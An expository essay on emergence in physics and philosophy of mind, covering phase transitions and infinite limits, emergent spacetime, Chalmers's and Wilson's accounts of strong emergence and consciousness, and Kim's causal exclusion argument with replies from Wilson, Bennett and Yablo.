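Types 0, 1 and 2 are forms of weak emergence. Type 3 is close to strong emergence. It adds new variables that would affect matter only in certain large-scale situations, so experiments on a few particles could miss them. Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to expect such variables.

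Carroll and Parola also split type 1 by the length of the shortest computer program that could carry out the coarse-graining. Emergence is direct (type 1a) if a short formula is enough, as it is for the centre of mass. It is incompressible (type 1b) if the program has to list which micro states correspond to which macro states. Their example of type 1b is the glider in the Game of Life, which seems doubtful because a program can recognise every glider from a list of sixteen small patterns, one for each of four stages in each of four directions of travel. A coarse-graining from atoms to living cells might be a better example. They do say that the split is a matter of degree.

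*Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) defines emergence as a disagreement between two routes from theories to the things they describe. What it calls ontological emergence occurs when a coarse theory refers to something that the detailed theory linked to it does not. The theory of fluids might meet both this definition and the one that requires agreement, since its predictions agree with those of molecular theory but it describes a continuous substance.

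### Whether phase transitions need an infinite system

A phase transition such as boiling involves a sudden jump or a sharp corner in some thermodynamic quantity. Physicists calculate such quantities from the partition function, Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), which has one term for every possible arrangement of the system. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, and so does any finite sum of them, so phase transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinite systems. Physicists were slow to accept this, and Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

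The philosopher Craig Callender turned the difficulty into a puzzle in 2001. It consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs only where the partition function has a singularity, such as a jump or a sharp corner.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions by means of the partition function.

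The philosopher Robert Batterman holds that singularities are essential. On his view, boiling is a real discontinuity that only the theory of an infinite system can represent, so it resists reduction to the theory of finitely many molecules. Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, describes Batterman as locating emergence in the limits that connect one theory with another. Universality makes his position more attractive. The explanation of why water and magnets share a critical exponent refers to a fixed point where the correlation length is infinite, whereas correlations in a cup of water cannot extend beyond the cup.

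John Norton, another philosopher, replied in 2012 that the limit of a property is not the same as a property of an infinite system. As a ball stretches into an ever longer cigar shape whose greatest radius stays at 1, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The cigar itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is exactly 2. The limit of the finite cases, 2.36, is therefore the better approximation for very long cigars. Norton thinks physicists use infinite limits in the same way, as approximations to large finite systems.

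Butterfield shows how a finite magnet approaches a jump. For a single spin in an outside field, let h = B/kT. The average value of the spin is then

(e^h − e^−h) / (e^h + e^−h) = tanh h

which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field changes from strongly negative to strongly positive. Adding more spins makes the rise steeper. In the simplest case, N spins are so tightly coupled that they always point the same way. Their average is tanh(Nh), if the magnet has time to settle. For a single spin, h has to change by 4 for the average to go from −0.96 to +0.96. For 10²⁰ spins, it has to change by only 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The curve is still smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump.

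A similar answer applies to universality. As a finite sample approaches its critical temperature, coarser and coarser descriptions of it move towards the fixed point, just as they would for an infinite sample. They turn away only when the correlation length becomes comparable with the size of the sample. For a centimetre of fluid, this happens within roughly a trillionth of the critical temperature, too close to notice in ordinary experiments. In a thin film it happens farther from the critical temperature, and physicists can observe the film changing from three-dimensional to two-dimensional behaviour.

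Butterfield therefore rejects Callender's third claim and adopts a proposal by Paul Mainwood that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if it is large enough and the corresponding infinite system would have a singularity. This definition allows the water in a kettle to boil, though "large enough" is vague, as is the word "boil".

Batterman is right that singularities and fixed points belong to the mathematics of infinite systems, and Mainwood's definition still refers to them. This doesn't show that boiling resists reduction, because the theory of finite systems also predicts how steep the change will be for any number of particles. The infinite system is needed to define the transition sharply, but not to explain how real liquids boil.

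### Novel behaviour that follows by deduction

Butterfield uses phase transitions to argue more generally that emergence and reduction are compatible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is robust, meaning that it does not depend on details, and novel compared with some other class of systems. He follows Nagel in defining reduction as the deduction of one theory's laws from another's. These ideas seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. He answers that behaviour in the limit can be deduced and still be novel compared with the cases that lead up to it.

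A simpler example, which he takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black slots. Suppose the wheel is biased so that the chance of the ball stopping at a point rises steadily from zero around the wheel, making the second half three times as likely as the first. With only two slots, black wins 75 per cent of the time. With 36 slots, each black slot is only slightly more likely than the red one before it, and black wins 51.4 per cent of the time. With 360 slots, it wins 50.1 per cent of the time. The odds also approach even under any other smooth bias as the number of slots grows, so the result is robust.

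The chances are exactly equal only in the limit, but they are nearly equal for a wheel that someone could build. Butterfield thinks that only this weaker, approximate kind of emergence is physically real. Whether the exact kind counts as reducible depends on how much one includes in the lower-level theory. One can deduce exact equality or a perfectly sharp phase transition from a theory that includes the limit, but not from one that covers only finite systems. He suggests that this explains some of the disagreement about whether thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics.

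Butterfield also finds supervenience unhelpful here, because it implies that each macro property corresponds to some collection of micro arrangements but does not show what those arrangements have in common. Followers of Broad could reply that behaviour one can deduce is not emergent. Butterfield doubts that the word has a single best meaning, so he would probably accept that they use it differently.

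### What counts as new if spacetime is emergent

Novelty is harder to judge if space itself is emergent, as some physicists who are trying to combine quantum mechanics with gravity believe. Many of them rely on the AdS/CFT correspondence, a conjecture in string theory that two very different theories agree on every prediction. One describes a universe with gravity. The other has no gravity and applies to that universe's boundary, which has one dimension fewer, much as the surface of a cylinder has one dimension fewer than its interior. According to a formula that Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed in 2006,

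S = A / 4Għ

Here S measures how strongly one region of the boundary is entangled with the rest, A is the area of the smallest surface in the interior that separates them, and G and ħ are constants of nature. The entanglement of every boundary region therefore determines the areas of many interior surfaces, which might be enough to reconstruct the interior's geometry.

Jaksland (2026), in *Spacetime from Entanglement*, applies two conditions to the claim that spacetime emerges from entanglement. The underlying facts must determine the emergent thing, and the emergent thing must be different in kind from anything among those facts. One can often meet the first condition by adding to the underlying facts, but this may violate the second. Jaksland finds that physicists are making three separate claims:

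- **Metric.** The metric fixes distances and durations. The most detailed derivation of the interior's metric starts from entanglement together with the boundary's own metric, so distances and durations are already among the underlying facts. This makes the novelty of the interior's metric doubtful.
- **Connectivity.** This is a matter of which regions of space join up. The underlying facts seem to include connections between regions, so the novelty is again doubtful.
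- **Gravity.** The boundary theory includes no gravity, so the way the interior's geometry responds to matter is new.

Whether the metric is emergent depends on how different it must be to count as new. A geometry with an extra dimension could arguably count as new even if it partly comes from another geometry. The broad definition of emergence has the same weakness, since the answer depends on how one describes the property. The correspondence also works in both directions, so it is unclear why the interior should emerge from the boundary and not the other way round. Jaksland sets this problem aside because someone may find a way to modify the correspondence.

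Carroll and Parola's definition compares two ways of evolving through time, so it cannot be applied if the fundamental theory has no time. Some philosophers argue that time cannot emerge from something timeless. Chua (2026), in *Physical Coherence and Time's Emergence*, prefers to ask whether each proposed derivation makes physical sense on its own terms. Chua and Callender (2021) criticised one well-known derivation because it relies on approximations that physicists normally justify by how systems change over time, so it seems to assume the time it is supposed to derive.

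## Strong emergence and the case of consciousness

Physicists who call a magnet emergent can usually explain, at least in outline, how its behaviour follows from its atoms. Strong emergentists claim that some things have no such explanation, however much anyone learns about their parts. One of the two main philosophical definitions of strong emergence concerns what someone could deduce from the parts, and the other concerns what the emergent property can cause.

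### Deduction and causal powers

Under Chalmers's criterion, the macro truths must be impossible to deduce even in principle, including by a being with unlimited powers of calculation who knows where every particle is at every moment. If even this being could not deduce something, the reason is not ignorance or limited computing power. Chalmers concludes that nature must then contain further basic laws that connect the levels, like Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

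These extra laws matter because "necessarily" has two senses in definitions of supervenience. The speeds of the molecules in a flask fix their average speed whatever the laws of nature are. The masses of the Earth and the Moon and the distance between them fix the attraction between them only because of the law of gravitation. Chalmers thinks that brain states fix experiences only in this second sense. On his view, an exact duplicate of someone's brain would have the same experiences in our world, but under other laws it might have none.

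*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) defines strong emergence by causal powers. A feature's powers are what it contributes to the things its owner can cause. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. A feature is strongly emergent if it depends on its owner's physical state at the time and has at least one power that this state lacks. Wilson calls the second requirement the New Power Condition. The physical state includes all the parts in their actual arrangement, so a brain's weight is not a new power. Thirst would be strongly emergent if it helped to move a hand towards a glass of water in a way that the particles in the nervous system, acting together, could not. Such an effect would violate causal closure.

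The two definitions give different results for a property that has no effects. Suppose a basic law of nature makes a rose look red to someone when her brain is in a certain state, but the red look itself never causes anything. Her neurons alone make her say "what a lovely red". The look is strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition, because nobody could deduce it from the physical facts, but not by Wilson's, because it has no powers.

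Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. It is compatible with causal closure but not with physicalism, because it treats the way an experience feels as something over and above the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the paradoxical consequence that an experience would play no part in explaining why anyone believes they are having it. Wilson excludes epiphenomenal properties from her account of emergence because she thinks differences in how experiences feel have effects.

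The definitions can also differ in the opposite case, where a feature follows from its physical base with absolute necessity but still has a power of its own. Some philosophers hold that a property's powers are essential to it, so that nothing could be an electric charge without attracting and repelling as charges do. If they are right, a physical state that gives rise to an emergent feature in our world would do so in every possible world. Wilson therefore rejects the idea that a feature is strongly emergent because its link to the base is merely lawful.

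### The argument that consciousness is strongly emergent

Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, which is consciousness. A creature is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it feels like to be that creature. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red.
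2. It is coherent to suppose that there is a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
3. For both reasons, the facts about experience cannot be deduced from the physical facts.
4. If the physical facts fixed them with absolute necessity, someone could deduce them.
5. Therefore the physical facts alone do not fix the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.
6. Experiences still vary regularly with brain states, so further basic laws must connect the two.

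The best-known version of the first step comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. He imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new.

Wilson replies that Mary's physical knowledge was incomplete. If physicalism is true, seeing red is a physical state, or consists in one, and people may be able to learn some facts about that state only by being in it. Physicalism doesn't require that every physical fact can be learned from a textbook. Wilson's reply is consistent, but it gives up the hope that physics could describe everything from the outside, and it doesn't explain why brain states should have facts that can be learned only by being in them. Other physicalists say that Mary learns a fact she already knew in a new way, much as someone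 who knows that Mark Twain wrote a certain novel might later learn that Samuel Clemens wrote it.

The usual reply to the second step is that people can conceive of impossible things. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, although water must contain hydrogen. Defenders of the argument answer that this person is really imagining some other clear, drinkable liquid, which is possible. They say this correction doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

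Chalmers defends the step from conceivable to possible with a general theory of meaning, on which people can work out what is possible partly from what their words mean. Wilson is willing to grant this, but thinks people should settle what words mean by looking for the best overall explanation, not by checking what they can imagine. If the best explanation of the link between brains and experiences is that they are the same thing, a world with our physics and no consciousness is impossible, however easy it is to picture. This reply blocks the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false, because physicalists still have to produce that explanation.

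Physicalists can accept the regularity in the sixth step but deny that it requires extra laws. If a pain just is a certain brain state, the two always occur together because they are the same thing, just as Mark Twain was always where Samuel Clemens was because they were the same man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two further difficulties for physicalists. First, people seem to be directly aware of their own experiences. A physical account would presumably treat an experience and the awareness of it as separate states, so the awareness could be mistaken. Someone lying contentedly on a warm beach could then be mistakenly aware of being in agony, which hardly seems conceivable. Second, sights, sounds and moods belong to a single experience, although the brain processes them in different places. Physicalists can point out that this unity seems weaker in some patients whose brain hemispheres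 have been surgically separated, which suggests that it depends on the brain's wiring, but they do not yet have a worked-out explanation of the unity.

None of these arguments shows that experience causes anything. If Chalmers is right about all six steps, consciousness is strongly emergent by his definition, but it might still not be by Wilson's.

Wilson's own candidate for a new power is free will. We seem to choose freely, in ways that no law of nature governs. She argues that we may take this experience at face value unless we have good reason not to, and that we have none. The most serious challenge comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a finger and note when they felt the urge to move it. A characteristic build-up of brain activity began about 400 milliseconds before the reported urge. Wilson suggests that the choice and the brain activity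 start together, but that the choice takes a moment to register as a complete thought.

Her reply to Libet is reasonable, but her starting point is doubtful. People feel that they could choose either way, but since they do not feel their neurons, it is hard to see how they could learn from that feeling whether laws govern what the neurons do.

### Panpsychism as an alternative

Some philosophers accept that experience cannot be deduced from physics as we know it but do not accept that it emerges. Hansen (2021), in *Strong Emergence and its Relation to Philosophy of Mind*, describes Galen Strawson's objection that if nothing about a brain's matter explains why experience arises from it, then the appearance of experience is a miracle, and a law under which it always appears only makes the miracle regular.

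Emergentists can answer that physics also has basic laws that nobody can explain. Strawson accepts brute facts at the most fundamental level, but not about anything that depends wholly on something else. Timothy O'Connor, a defender of strong emergence, thinks this confuses depending on something with being constituted by it. An emergent property could be fundamental because nothing else constitutes it, even though it appears only when matter is suitably arranged.

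Panpsychists hold that simple matter already has experience of some kind, so nothing wholly new has to appear when brains evolve. But they have to explain how the tiny experiences of countless particles combine into one person's experience of a sunset. If the person's experience can't be deduced from those of the particles, panpsychism still needs strong emergence, only at a different point.

### Molecules, crystals and measurements

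Chalmers doubts that there are cases of strong emergence other than consciousness. He argues that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest, including chemistry, biology and economics. Several philosophers and physicists disagree. Most of their examples come from the puzzle that the equations of quantum mechanics treat many possibilities alike while the world contains only one of them.

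The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry concludes from pairs such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, which have the same Hamiltonian, that molecular structure may be strongly emergent. Scerri replied that a molecule's interaction with its surroundings may help to fix its structure, though the details of his proposal rely on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under Chalmers's definition, the micro facts include the position of every atom, and anyone who knew those positions could tell the two compounds apart. Hendry's example is therefore a case of strong emergence in Chalmers's sense only if the quantum description leaves the nuclei without definite positions.

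David Yates argues from the shape of a water molecule. The molecule is bent, so its negative charge lies slightly to one side of its positive charge, and it tends to line up with an electric field. A straight molecule with the same atoms would not do this. Yates holds that the shape consists entirely in the positions of the atoms and yet gives the molecule a power that those positions do not. Wilson objects that the shape can be deduced from facts about the atoms, as Yates accepts, and that the need to mention it in an explanation does not show that it has new powers. Her definition compares a feature with all the parts in their arrangement, and that arrangement already includes the bend.

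Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, claims that the properties of semiconductors are strongly emergent, and his argument uses some simple algebra. Let m be the microscopic theory, S a symmetry such as shifting everything slightly to the left, and C a coarse-graining that produces the macro theory M. The basic laws are the same everywhere, so S(m) = m. If it makes no difference whether one shifts or coarse-grains first, then

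S(M) = S(C(m)) = C(S(m)) = C(m) = M

The macro theory must therefore have the same symmetry as the micro theory. But a crystal lacks this symmetry, because shifting it by half the distance between its atoms puts atoms where the gaps were. Ellis concludes that physicists get the right answer only by adding to the micro theory something they learned from the crystal. His main example is the phonon, a vibration of the whole lattice that behaves like a particle and scatters electrons. He infers that the crystal alters what happens among its electrons, and that microphysics is not causally complete.

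The weak point is that m can stand for either the laws or the state of the atoms. The laws are symmetric, but the positions of the atoms in a particular crystal are not, so coarse-graining those positions gives an asymmetric result. Similarly, the rules of the Game of Life are the same for every cell, but a glider occupies a particular part of the grid. Ellis himself says that the formation of the crystal is weakly emergent, because the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. Once they have settled, their positions are micro facts, and physicists can calculate the phonons from those positions and the forces between the atoms.

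Drossel's *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) relies more on how physicists work. She quotes the Nobel laureate Anthony Leggett, who called supposed derivations of the behaviour of solids from microscopic principles "almost all bogus". His example is Ohm's law, that the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. Leggett said that physicists derive it only by adding assumptions they would hardly have thought of without knowing the answer, and that someone may "prove" it quite generally and then find that it fails for superconductors.

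Drossel adds that nobody will ever do the full calculation. Even for 1,000 particles with two possible states each, a complete quantum description takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. She therefore regards the belief that everything could be derived in principle as an untestable metaphysical commitment. But the same limit prevents anyone from showing that the calculation would fail. Broad's archangel could do the calculation, and strong emergentists need a reason to think he would get the wrong answer.

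She also cites the neutron, which decays within minutes on its own but can last indefinitely inside a nucleus. Physicists explain the difference by the energies of the neutrons and protons in the nucleus, so the example shows that a particle's surroundings affect what it does, but not that the whole has a power its parts lack.

Drossel's strongest argument is that physicists' approximations contradict quantum mechanics. When they calculate phonons or chemical bonds, they usually treat the nuclei as having definite positions. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how quantum states change, allows an object to be in a superposition, such as a combination of being in one place and being in another. It also implies that superpositions spread from one object to another. If a detector's needle moves left for one state of an electron and right for another, and the electron is in a superposition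 of the two, then according to the equation the needle ends up in a superposition as well. But people only ever see the needle on one side. Leggett and Drossel conclude that quantum mechanics must stop applying somewhere between atoms and everyday objects.

In *Quantum Processes Under Epistemic Constraints*, Premkumar Immanuel (2026) sorts the responses to this problem into attempts to interpret, modify or reconstruct quantum theory. Whether measurement is a case of strong emergence depends partly on which response is right. On some "collapse" interpretations, the Schrödinger equation holds until someone makes a measurement, when the superposition jumps to one outcome. Chalmers points out that this would be downward causation, because a special rule would take effect only when matter formed something complex enough to count as a measuring device. The jump would involve emergent behaviour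 but no emergent quality. If consciousness causes the jump, as a few physicists have proposed, it would involve both.

However, nobody has said exactly what makes something a measurement, and other responses have no such rule. On the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse, and in some modified theories single particles collapse at random, whether or not anyone is measuring them. Measurement may therefore be a case of strong emergence, but that depends on which response is correct, which is still an open question. Hendry's argument about molecules and what remains of the argument about crystals similarly depend on open questions.

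### Evidence from physics

Strong emergence does not contradict the basic equations of physics, as McLaughlin pointed out even though he rejected British Emergentism. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration does not specify which forces exist, and the Schrödinger equation does not specify which kinds of energy exist, so physicists could add a force that appears only in living brains without changing either equation. McLaughlin objected that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" that such forces exist.

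*Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) reports that most scientists have an instinctive aversion to strong emergence, and quotes Bedau's description of it as "uncomfortably like magic". Carroll and Parola give a more specific reason to doubt it. A brain consists of electrons, quarks and photons, and quantum field theory, the most accurate theory of such particles, predicts how any arrangement of them will change. If consciousness is strongly emergent, they argue, those predictions must be wrong for the electrons in a brain. They concede that this is conceivable but find it hard to imagine how the theory could fail there or what would replace it.

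Epiphenomenalists escape this argument because, on their view, the electrons do exactly what the theory predicts. But they must deny that the pain of a toothache ever causes anyone to visit a dentist. Wilson and others who believe in new powers must accept that the theory's predictions fail. They can say that a new interaction might appear only in highly organised matter, which makes strong emergence possible but gives no reason to expect it.

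In *Reality goes beyond physics*, Ellis answers a similar argument about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the position of every particle and calculates the future. He says the demon could not predict a chess player's thoughts from her brain, because new information from outside reaches it every second. This is true if the demon knows only about the brain, but a demon who also knows about the opponent, the board and the light bouncing off it has the missing information. The objection therefore leaves Carroll and Parola's argument intact.

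### Whether the base already has the new power

Other critics think the idea of a new power undermines itself. Suppose particles arranged as in a thirsty person's brain always give rise to thirst, and the thirst then moves the person's hand. Particles in that arrangement can therefore move the hand, by giving rise to thirst. But the emergentist claimed that the particles lacked this power. Philosophers call this the collapse objection, because the emergent property's power seems to collapse into its base.

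One reply distinguishes having a power directly from having it indirectly. The particles can move the hand only by way of thirst, whereas thirst needs no further intermediary. Similarly, being able to hire a pianist does not give someone a pianist's skill. Another reply, from Wilson, ties powers to the fundamental interactions behind them. A magnet, for example, attracts pins because of electromagnetism, not gravity. If thirst moves the hand through an interaction that physicists do not yet recognise, its power is new relative to the interactions they do recognise. Wilson accepts that the particles would also have this power relative to a complete list that included the new interaction.

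Sydney Shoemaker comes close to accepting the collapse, suggesting that particles have "latent" powers that appear only in certain arrangements. Chalmers notes that one could likewise describe downward causation with very complicated low-level laws for special arrangements of particles. These accounts differ on whether the power belongs to the particles or to the whole, but on any of them, particles in a brain would move in ways that nobody could predict from the laws that govern them elsewhere. O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong argue that a law about the whole would then be the better explanation because it would be simpler than a long list of exceptions for particles.

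The collapse objection therefore shows that "new power" needs careful definition, but it does not rule out strong emergence. Whether strong emergence occurs is a factual question about how particles behave in complex wholes.

### What would count as evidence

Wilson proposes looking for apparent violations of conservation laws, and cites beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, as a precedent. The nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy, so physicists expected every electron from a given kind of decay to carry away the same amount. Early in the twentieth century they found that the electrons had a wide range of energies, as if some energy had vanished. They eventually explained this by an unseen particle, the neutrino, and a new fundamental interaction, the weak nuclear force. Since a nucleus is a complex system, Wilson thinks the case shows that scientists are willing to posit new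 interactions for such systems when the evidence calls for them.

The example only partly supports her argument. It shows that missing energy can lead physicists to a new force. But the weak force also makes muons decay, and muons have no known parts, so the force does not appear only in complex wholes.

To find strong emergence in a brain, researchers would need to measure electrons or ions moving in a way that the known forces do not predict. The discrepancy would have to depend on how the tissue was organised, appearing in a working brain but not in the same matter arranged differently. They would also have to rule out an undiscovered particle of an ordinary, non-emergent kind as the cause. Researchers have found no such effect, but they have not tracked the particles in a living brain closely enough to exclude a small one. By the same standard, Wilson sees little support at present for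 strong emergence in complex systems that have no minds. No measurement of this kind could detect an epiphenomenal property, because the particles would move in the same way with or without it.

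## The argument that higher-level causes are redundant

Most people who think that thirst can make someone reach for a glass of water also think that every neuron obeys ordinary physics. From 1989 onwards, Jaegwon Kim argued that both can be true only if thirst is itself a physical state. If the neurons are enough to move the arm, the thirst seems to contribute nothing. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, because the physical cause seems to exclude any other.

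### Thirst and a glass of water

Wilson sets out the argument as six claims that cannot all be true. Applied to thirst, they are:

1. Dependence: thirst depends on a state of the brain at the same moment, and the laws of nature ensure that this brain state always brings thirst with it.
2. Reality: both the thirst and the brain state exist.
3. Efficacy: thirst causes things.
4. Distinctness: thirst is not the same thing as the brain state.
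5. Causal closure: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
6. No general overdetermination: apart from cases like two rocks hitting a window together, effects do not have two separate causes, each enough on its own.

Suppose thirst makes someone's arm move towards a glass. Causal closure implies that the movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state underlying the thirst. Efficacy implies that the thirst is also a cause, and distinctness implies that it is a different one. The movement therefore has two causes, each sufficient on its own. The same is true of everything else people do out of thirst, hunger or fear, and the sixth claim rules out such widespread double causation.

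The argument also applies when thirst causes another mental state, such as a desire for a drink. That desire depends on a later brain state, which has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state underlying the thirst. The earlier brain state thus causes the desire by causing the later one, which is sufficient for the desire, and the thirst again looks like an unnecessary second cause.

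Kim also argued that the way to change a mental state is to change what underlies it, as aspirin relieves a headache by acting on the body. So if thirst causes a desire, it must do so by changing the brain. This is downward causation, in which a whole, or a property of it, causes changes in its own parts. If Kim is right, mental states cannot affect one another without downward causation.

Kim regarded downward causation as central to emergentism. He described emergents as having powers "to influence and control the direction of the lower-level processes" from which they emerge (quoted in Onnis, 2023, *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*). The neuroscientist Roger Sperry illustrated the idea with a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its atoms along paths they would not follow on their own.

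Kim distinguished two readings of the claim that a wheel's rolling moves its atoms. If the rolling at a given instant makes the atoms move as they do at that same instant, the explanation is circular, because the rolling consists of those motions. If the rolling makes the atoms move in a certain way a moment later, the explanation is not circular, but the atoms' present motions and the forces on them are also enough to produce the later motions. Downward causation over time is therefore coherent, but it looks redundant.

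### Which claim each position gives up

Each of the main positions on the mind avoids the contradiction by rejecting a different one of the six claims.

| Position | Claim it rejects | What it implies about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Dependence | Thirst belongs to a mind that does not depend on the brain in this way |
| Eliminativism | Reality | There are brain states but no thirst |
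| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | Thirst exists but causes nothing |
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | Thirst is a brain state |
| Strong emergentism | Causal closure | The brain state alone would not have moved the arm |
| Weak emergentism | No general overdetermination | Thirst and the brain state both move the arm, and this is harmless |

Kim chose reductive physicalism. Wilson argues that only the last two positions leave thirst emergent, since the others make it independent of the brain, unreal, without effects or identical with a brain state. Strong emergentists must claim that thirst has a power the brain state lacks, and there is little evidence so far for such a power. Dualists cannot explain how thirst moves the arm just by denying that it depends on the brain. The movement would still have a sufficient physical cause, so a dualist who holds that minds move arms without overdetermination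 must also reject causal closure.

The wording of causal closure matters. In Onnis's outline of the 1989 paper, Kim goes from the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause to the claim that physical events have only physical causes. The second claim does not follow from the first, and it would rule out weak emergentism from the start. For this reason, Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, prefers to call the premise "completeness".

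Onnis asks why thirst must cause anything to be real. Kim relied on a principle he credited to Samuel Alexander, that to be real is to have causal powers. Onnis points out that Alexander himself rejected the notion of causal power, and that there are other tests of reality, such as whether our best theories need the thing in question. Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, answers that the case for higher-level causes doesn't depend on Alexander's principle, since laws in chemistry and biology describe what causes what, and everyone has pulled away from something because it hurt. Wilson seems right. Dropping the principle allows thirst to be real without causing anything, but that is epiphenomenalism, which few people find attractive.

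### Wilson's shared powers

Wilson bases a definition of weak emergence on the last row of the table. A feature is weakly emergent if it depends on a base feature at the same time and has some, but not all, of the base feature's powers. Unlike Chalmers's and Bedau's definitions, Wilson's does not involve surprise or simulation.

Suppose an electrode in the brain gives a reading that depends on exactly which neurons are firing. The brain state has the power to move the arm and the power to produce that exact reading. Thirst has only the first power, since the same thirst with slightly different neurons firing would have given a different reading. When the arm moves, the single power at work belongs to both the thirst and the brain state. Wilson compares this to a plane landing. The plane and its wheels both touch the runway, but nobody thinks the runway has been touched twice in any troubling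 sense.

Kim assumed that a higher-level cause must have a new causal power. Wilson thinks it is enough for the cause to have a distinctive subset of the powers of its lower-level basis, because that subset matches what makes a difference to the outcome. For example, a thirsty person would still have reached for the drink with a slightly different neural basis for their thirst.

Bennett, who also thinks that thirst and the brain state can both be causes, doubts that Wilson's explanation is as simple as it looks. Two causes can overdetermine an effect even if one has fewer powers than the other, or if their powers are exactly similar. A rock has fewer powers than a phone, but someone who throws both at a window can still overdetermine its breaking, and two identical rocks are the standard case of overdetermination. To avoid overdetermination, the thirst and the brain state must share one and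 the same power, just as two people who pay a toll with a single banknote from their joint savings have paid only once. Bennett thinks this commits Wilson to powers that one can count and track, like "pebbles in a bucket".

Wilson replies that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect in given circumstances. Even someone who thinks causation is nothing but regular succession can say that two features make the same contribution. She adds that the causes are the thirst and the brain state, not the power they share. This lets her assume less about powers, but it also weakens the explanation. If the shared power is not a thing in its own right, saying that the thirst and the brain state make one contribution comes close to restating that they do not overdetermine the movement.

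Bennett proposes a different test, on which two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would still have produced it without the other. Two rocks pass this test, because either would have broken the window alone. Applying the test to thirst requires asking what would have happened if the brain state had occurred without the thirst. Physicalists think the brain state could not have occurred without the thirst, so the question has no significant answer and there is no overdetermination.

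Wilson's proposed counterexample does not refute Bennett's test for overdetermination. In the example, two children agree that neither will throw unless the other does. Wilson says that their throws overdetermine the window's breaking, even though neither child would have thrown without the other. But the test concerns what would have happened if one child had thrown and the other had not. In that case, the child who threw would have broken the agreement, and the window would still have broken.

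Wilson also objects that philosophers disagree about how to judge what would have happened, and that the judgment can change with the context. A stronger objection is that some strong emergentists also think the brain state could not occur without the thirst. By Bennett's test, their view would avoid overdetermination too, so the test cannot show what is special about the physicalist's answer.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, finds a gap in Wilson's definition of weak emergence. A basic law of nature might link a brain state to thirst even if thirst had only some of that state's powers. Thirst would then meet the definition, although physicalism would be false. He suggests requiring that the linking law hold because of physical laws and conditions, and Wilson is open to such an amendment.

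It is also unclear why thirst should have the particular powers it has. Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, imagines a base feature with four powers. There are fourteen ways of choosing some but not all of them, and presumably most of these selections do not correspond to anything scientists study. Wilson's partial answer is that physical constraints remove some of the ways a system can vary, along with the powers tied to them. A bead threaded on a wire, for example, can move only along the wire instead of in three dimensions. She also accepts the suggestion that, in biochemistry, evolution has picked out the powers that matter to an organism.

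Paolini Paoletti objects that only some constraints produce a recognisable higher-level feature, and that Wilson's account does not explain which ones do. He proposes that the feature itself unifies its powers. But if thirst explains why certain powers of the neurons belong together, it is no longer obvious that the neurons explain everything about thirst.

### Whether fewer powers amount to autonomy

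Even if Wilson has avoided overdetermination, this does not show that thirst is independent of the brain in any interesting way. The screwdriver on a penknife can do fewer things than the whole knife, so the two are not identical, but the knife also does everything the screwdriver does. McLaughlin raises the same objection to weakly emergent features, whose every effect is already an effect of the base. He thinks Wilson needs to explain how this could happen and what the higher-level feature adds.

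The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Emergent Properties* describes a related objection from simplicity. If the physical facts settle everything, one could treat "thirst" as a convenient word for a range of brain states and not count it among the things that exist. Reductionists and strong emergentists both use this objection, since they agree that a feature must have more than just some of its base's powers to count as existing.

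Wilson's best response is that the selection matches a real pattern in what would have happened under other conditions. The argument then depends less on how many powers thirst has and more on how well thirst fits the effect, and an earlier reply to Kim was already based on that fit.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation" describes a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks at a scarlet tile. It would be odd to say that it pecked because the tile was scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about but no unnecessary detail.

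To test this, one imagines the more general feature without the more specific one. If the tile had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so the tile did not need to be scarlet. Being coloured was not enough, because the pigeon ignores green tiles. Yablo thought thirst is related to its brain state much as red is to scarlet. The brain state is one specific way of being thirsty, and the person would still have reached for the glass if she had been thirsty in some other way.

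This answers the complaint about the penknife better than counting powers does, because thirst, unlike the brain state, has the right level of detail to count as the cause of the reach. Thirst does not need a power of its own for this, just as a red tile does not need a power that scarlet tiles lack.

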